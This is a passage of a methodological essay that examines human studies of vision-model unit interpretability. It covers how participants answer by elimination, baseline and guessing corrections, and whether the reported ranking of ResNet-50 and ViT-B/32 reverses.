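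Almost every unit scored lower when the trials became harder, but some scores fell much more than others. The size of the drop was not strongly related to a unit's score in the easy trials, so a unit that people predicted well on extreme images could be hard to predict on ordinary ones. Some of this variation is probably noise, because each unit received few responses. The researchers also mistakenly kept only 63 of the 80 units the same across difficulty levels, but average scores fell just as clearly for those 63 alone.

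These results limit what a ranking based on extreme images can show. Suppose people are right in 80% of easy trials for two models, but in 70% of medium trials for one and 60% for the other. The standard test would rate the models equal, even though people understand the first model's units better over most of the units' activation range.

We don't know whether this happens among the nine models, because people took the harder trials for only two of them. In the automatic survey, less extreme query images changed part of the order, but GoogLeNet still came first. Testing people on medium trials for all nine models would be more informative than testing them on very hard ones, since models also look alike when everyone is close to guessing.

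The extreme images came from earlier work by Borowski and colleagues, who wanted to know how helpful feature visualization could be at best and so designed the task to get the highest possible scores. They warned that the results might not hold for less extreme images. An easy task suits that aim, but it is a weakness when comparing models if they differ mainly in how well people understand the models' ordinary responses.

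### Answering by elimination

People can also answer by elimination, without knowing what the unit detects. In the earlier trial with the stairs and the balloon, the weakly activating references include a cloudy sky. If the balloon is floating in front of clouds, a participant can reject it without noticing any stripes.

A few participants already described this strategy to Borowski and colleagues in interviews after the first experiment, saying that the choice was trivial once they had identified the weakly activating query image. In the second experiment, the researchers showed one or nine references of each kind, with or without the weakly activating ones. People tended to do better with the weakly activating references.

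In 2026, Colin and colleagues tested how well people can do by elimination alone. They took trials for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 from the 2023 study and kept the weakly activating references, but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images reveal little or nothing about what activates the unit. If the test measured only whether people understand what activates a unit, participants should have been right half the time.

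| Model | Participants | Trials | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1% to 62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3% to 55.9% |

Both scores are significantly above 50%, and ResNet-50's is 6.4 points higher than ViT-B/32's. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the trials as independent even though each participant answered 40 of them. But ResNet-50's score is far enough above 50% that a wider interval would probably still exclude 50%.

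Earlier experiments could not have revealed this shortcut. When Borowski and colleagues showed people no references, scores were close to 50%, but removing the references also removed the weakly activating images that make elimination possible. Zimmermann and colleagues also included a group without references in the 2021 occlusion experiment, but the 2023 study had no such condition and used 50% as the baseline for every model.

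Elimination is arguably a legitimate way to predict which image activates a unit more. The weakly activating references are the images with the lowest activations, so whatever they have in common may suppress the unit. Someone who recognizes it has learned something true about the unit and can use it to make correct predictions, and the 2023 study defines interpretability as the ability to make such predictions. But this knowledge helps mainly when one of the two images activates the unit extremely weakly, and it doesn't tell people what the unit detects, which is usually what researchers want to know.

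The control experiment also doesn't show how often people use elimination in the original trials. They may not need it when the strongly activating references have an obvious theme. In the control, some participants may have tried to match the query images to the uninformative references, which would have pushed their scores towards 50%. The baselines of 60.0% and 53.6% are therefore only estimates of how much elimination can contribute.

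### Does the ranking reverse?

Colin and colleagues argue that subtracting each model's baseline reverses the order of the two models. They give the original scores as 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. The subtraction leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26.4 for ViT-B/32, which they round up to 27.

Subtraction is a common way to measure how much an explanation helps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. This works well when the baselines are equal, but when they differ, the model with the lower baseline has more room to improve. If people were right in every trial for both models, subtraction would still score ViT-B/32 higher than ResNet-50, at 46.4 points to 40.

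The usual correction for guessing avoids this problem. It assumes that people know the answer in a share *k* of trials and are right at the baseline rate *b* in the rest. The expected score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*, and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

For ResNet-50, this is (0.83 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.575. For ViT-B/32, it is (0.80 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) = 0.569. This calculation turns the reversal that Colin and colleagues found into a near tie. They don't report the calculation, but they use the same idea in their clicking task, where an above-average click is scored by how much of the gap between the average and the maximum it covers.

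The correction for guessing assumes that people either know the answer or rely entirely on the baseline strategy. They might instead combine partial evidence from both sets of references, as the program behind the automatic score does. In that program's formula, separate pieces of evidence multiply the odds of a correct answer, so dividing by the baseline odds removes the effect of elimination. ResNet-50's odds of 83 to 17 are 4.88, and dividing by the baseline odds of 1.5 gives 3.25, which corresponds to a score of 76.5%. The same calculation for ViT-B/32 gives 77.6%.

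| Way of comparing the models | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% | ResNet-50 by 3 points |
| Score minus baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points | ViT-B/32 by 3.4 points |
| Correction for guessing | 57.5% | 56.9% | ResNet-50 by 0.6 points |
| Odds divided by baseline odds | 76.5% | 77.6% | ViT-B/32 by 1.1 points |

The leader therefore depends on how one assumes people combine the two kinds of evidence, and the control experiment doesn't tell us that.

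None of these leads is clearly larger than its uncertainty, either. If scores vary between units as much as in the pilot study, the original 3-point difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the 3.4-point difference after subtraction has one of about 2.8. The original scores and the baselines also come from different groups of participants, which matters because scores on GoogLeNet differed by 8 points between the laboratory and the online repeat.

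The experiment is still a serious problem for the 2023 ranking because it shows that the same score can mean different things for different models. This effect is large enough to remove ResNet-50's lead, but the experiment does not show that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.

### The seven models without a baseline

Nobody seems to have measured baselines for the other seven models, so we cannot correct their scores. Baselines from one convolutional network (ResNet-50) and one transformer (ViT-B/32) are too few to assume that all convolutional networks have high baselines. The missing baseline for GoogLeNet matters most, because network dissection and the human study rank it differently. Its advantage over ResNet-50 would grow if its baseline were 50%, and could disappear if its baseline were well above 60%.

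Unequal baselines might hide a difference between two models. Suppose people are right in 80% of trials for both models, but one has a baseline of 50% and the other 60%. After the correction for guessing, the models score 60% and 50%. This 10-point gap is only half as large as the 2023 study's threshold, which was 10 points before correction. With a baseline of 50% for both models, original scores of 80% and 70% would become 60% and 40%, a corrected gap of 20 points. For equal scores of 80% to hide a gap that large, a model with a baseline of 50% would have to be compared with one whose baseline was about 67%.

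If the missing baselines are between 50% and 60%, correcting for them could change the order of the models but would be unlikely to reveal a practically relevant difference between models with equal scores. This estimate covers only elimination, and differences that appear on less extreme images would add to it.

The automatic score doesn't settle whether the test can tell models apart, because it uses the same weakly activating references and the researchers validated it against uncorrected human scores. Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* presents the close match with the human ranking as evidence for the score. But the program that computes the score could help estimate the missing baselines. Researchers could give it the uninformative references from the control experiment and check whether it reproduces the human results of 60.0% and 53.6%.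 If it did, they could run it on the other seven models with almost no extra work.

Zimmermann and colleagues don't appear to have replied to the control experiment, which did not yet exist when they introduced the automatic score in 2024. In their 2023 paper, they conceded that a different test might change the results but argued that theirs closely resembles how researchers study units in practice. The test's display only partly resembles that practice. Borowski and colleagues had noted that publications often show a single strongly activating image for a unit and only occasionally include weakly activating ones.

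Studies without weakly activating references have found larger differences between models. Scores in the clicking task ranged from 71% to 86% across six transformers, and Dreyer and colleagues report that interpretability "differs strongly" between common pre-trained models. But these studies also used different models and layers, and the clicking task tested learned features instead of units, so we cannot attribute the larger differences to the missing references. A more direct test would be to repeat the 2023 study with the same units and query images but only strongly activating references. Borowski and colleagues have already used this display for GoogLeNet, and the published dataset contains the images for all nine models.
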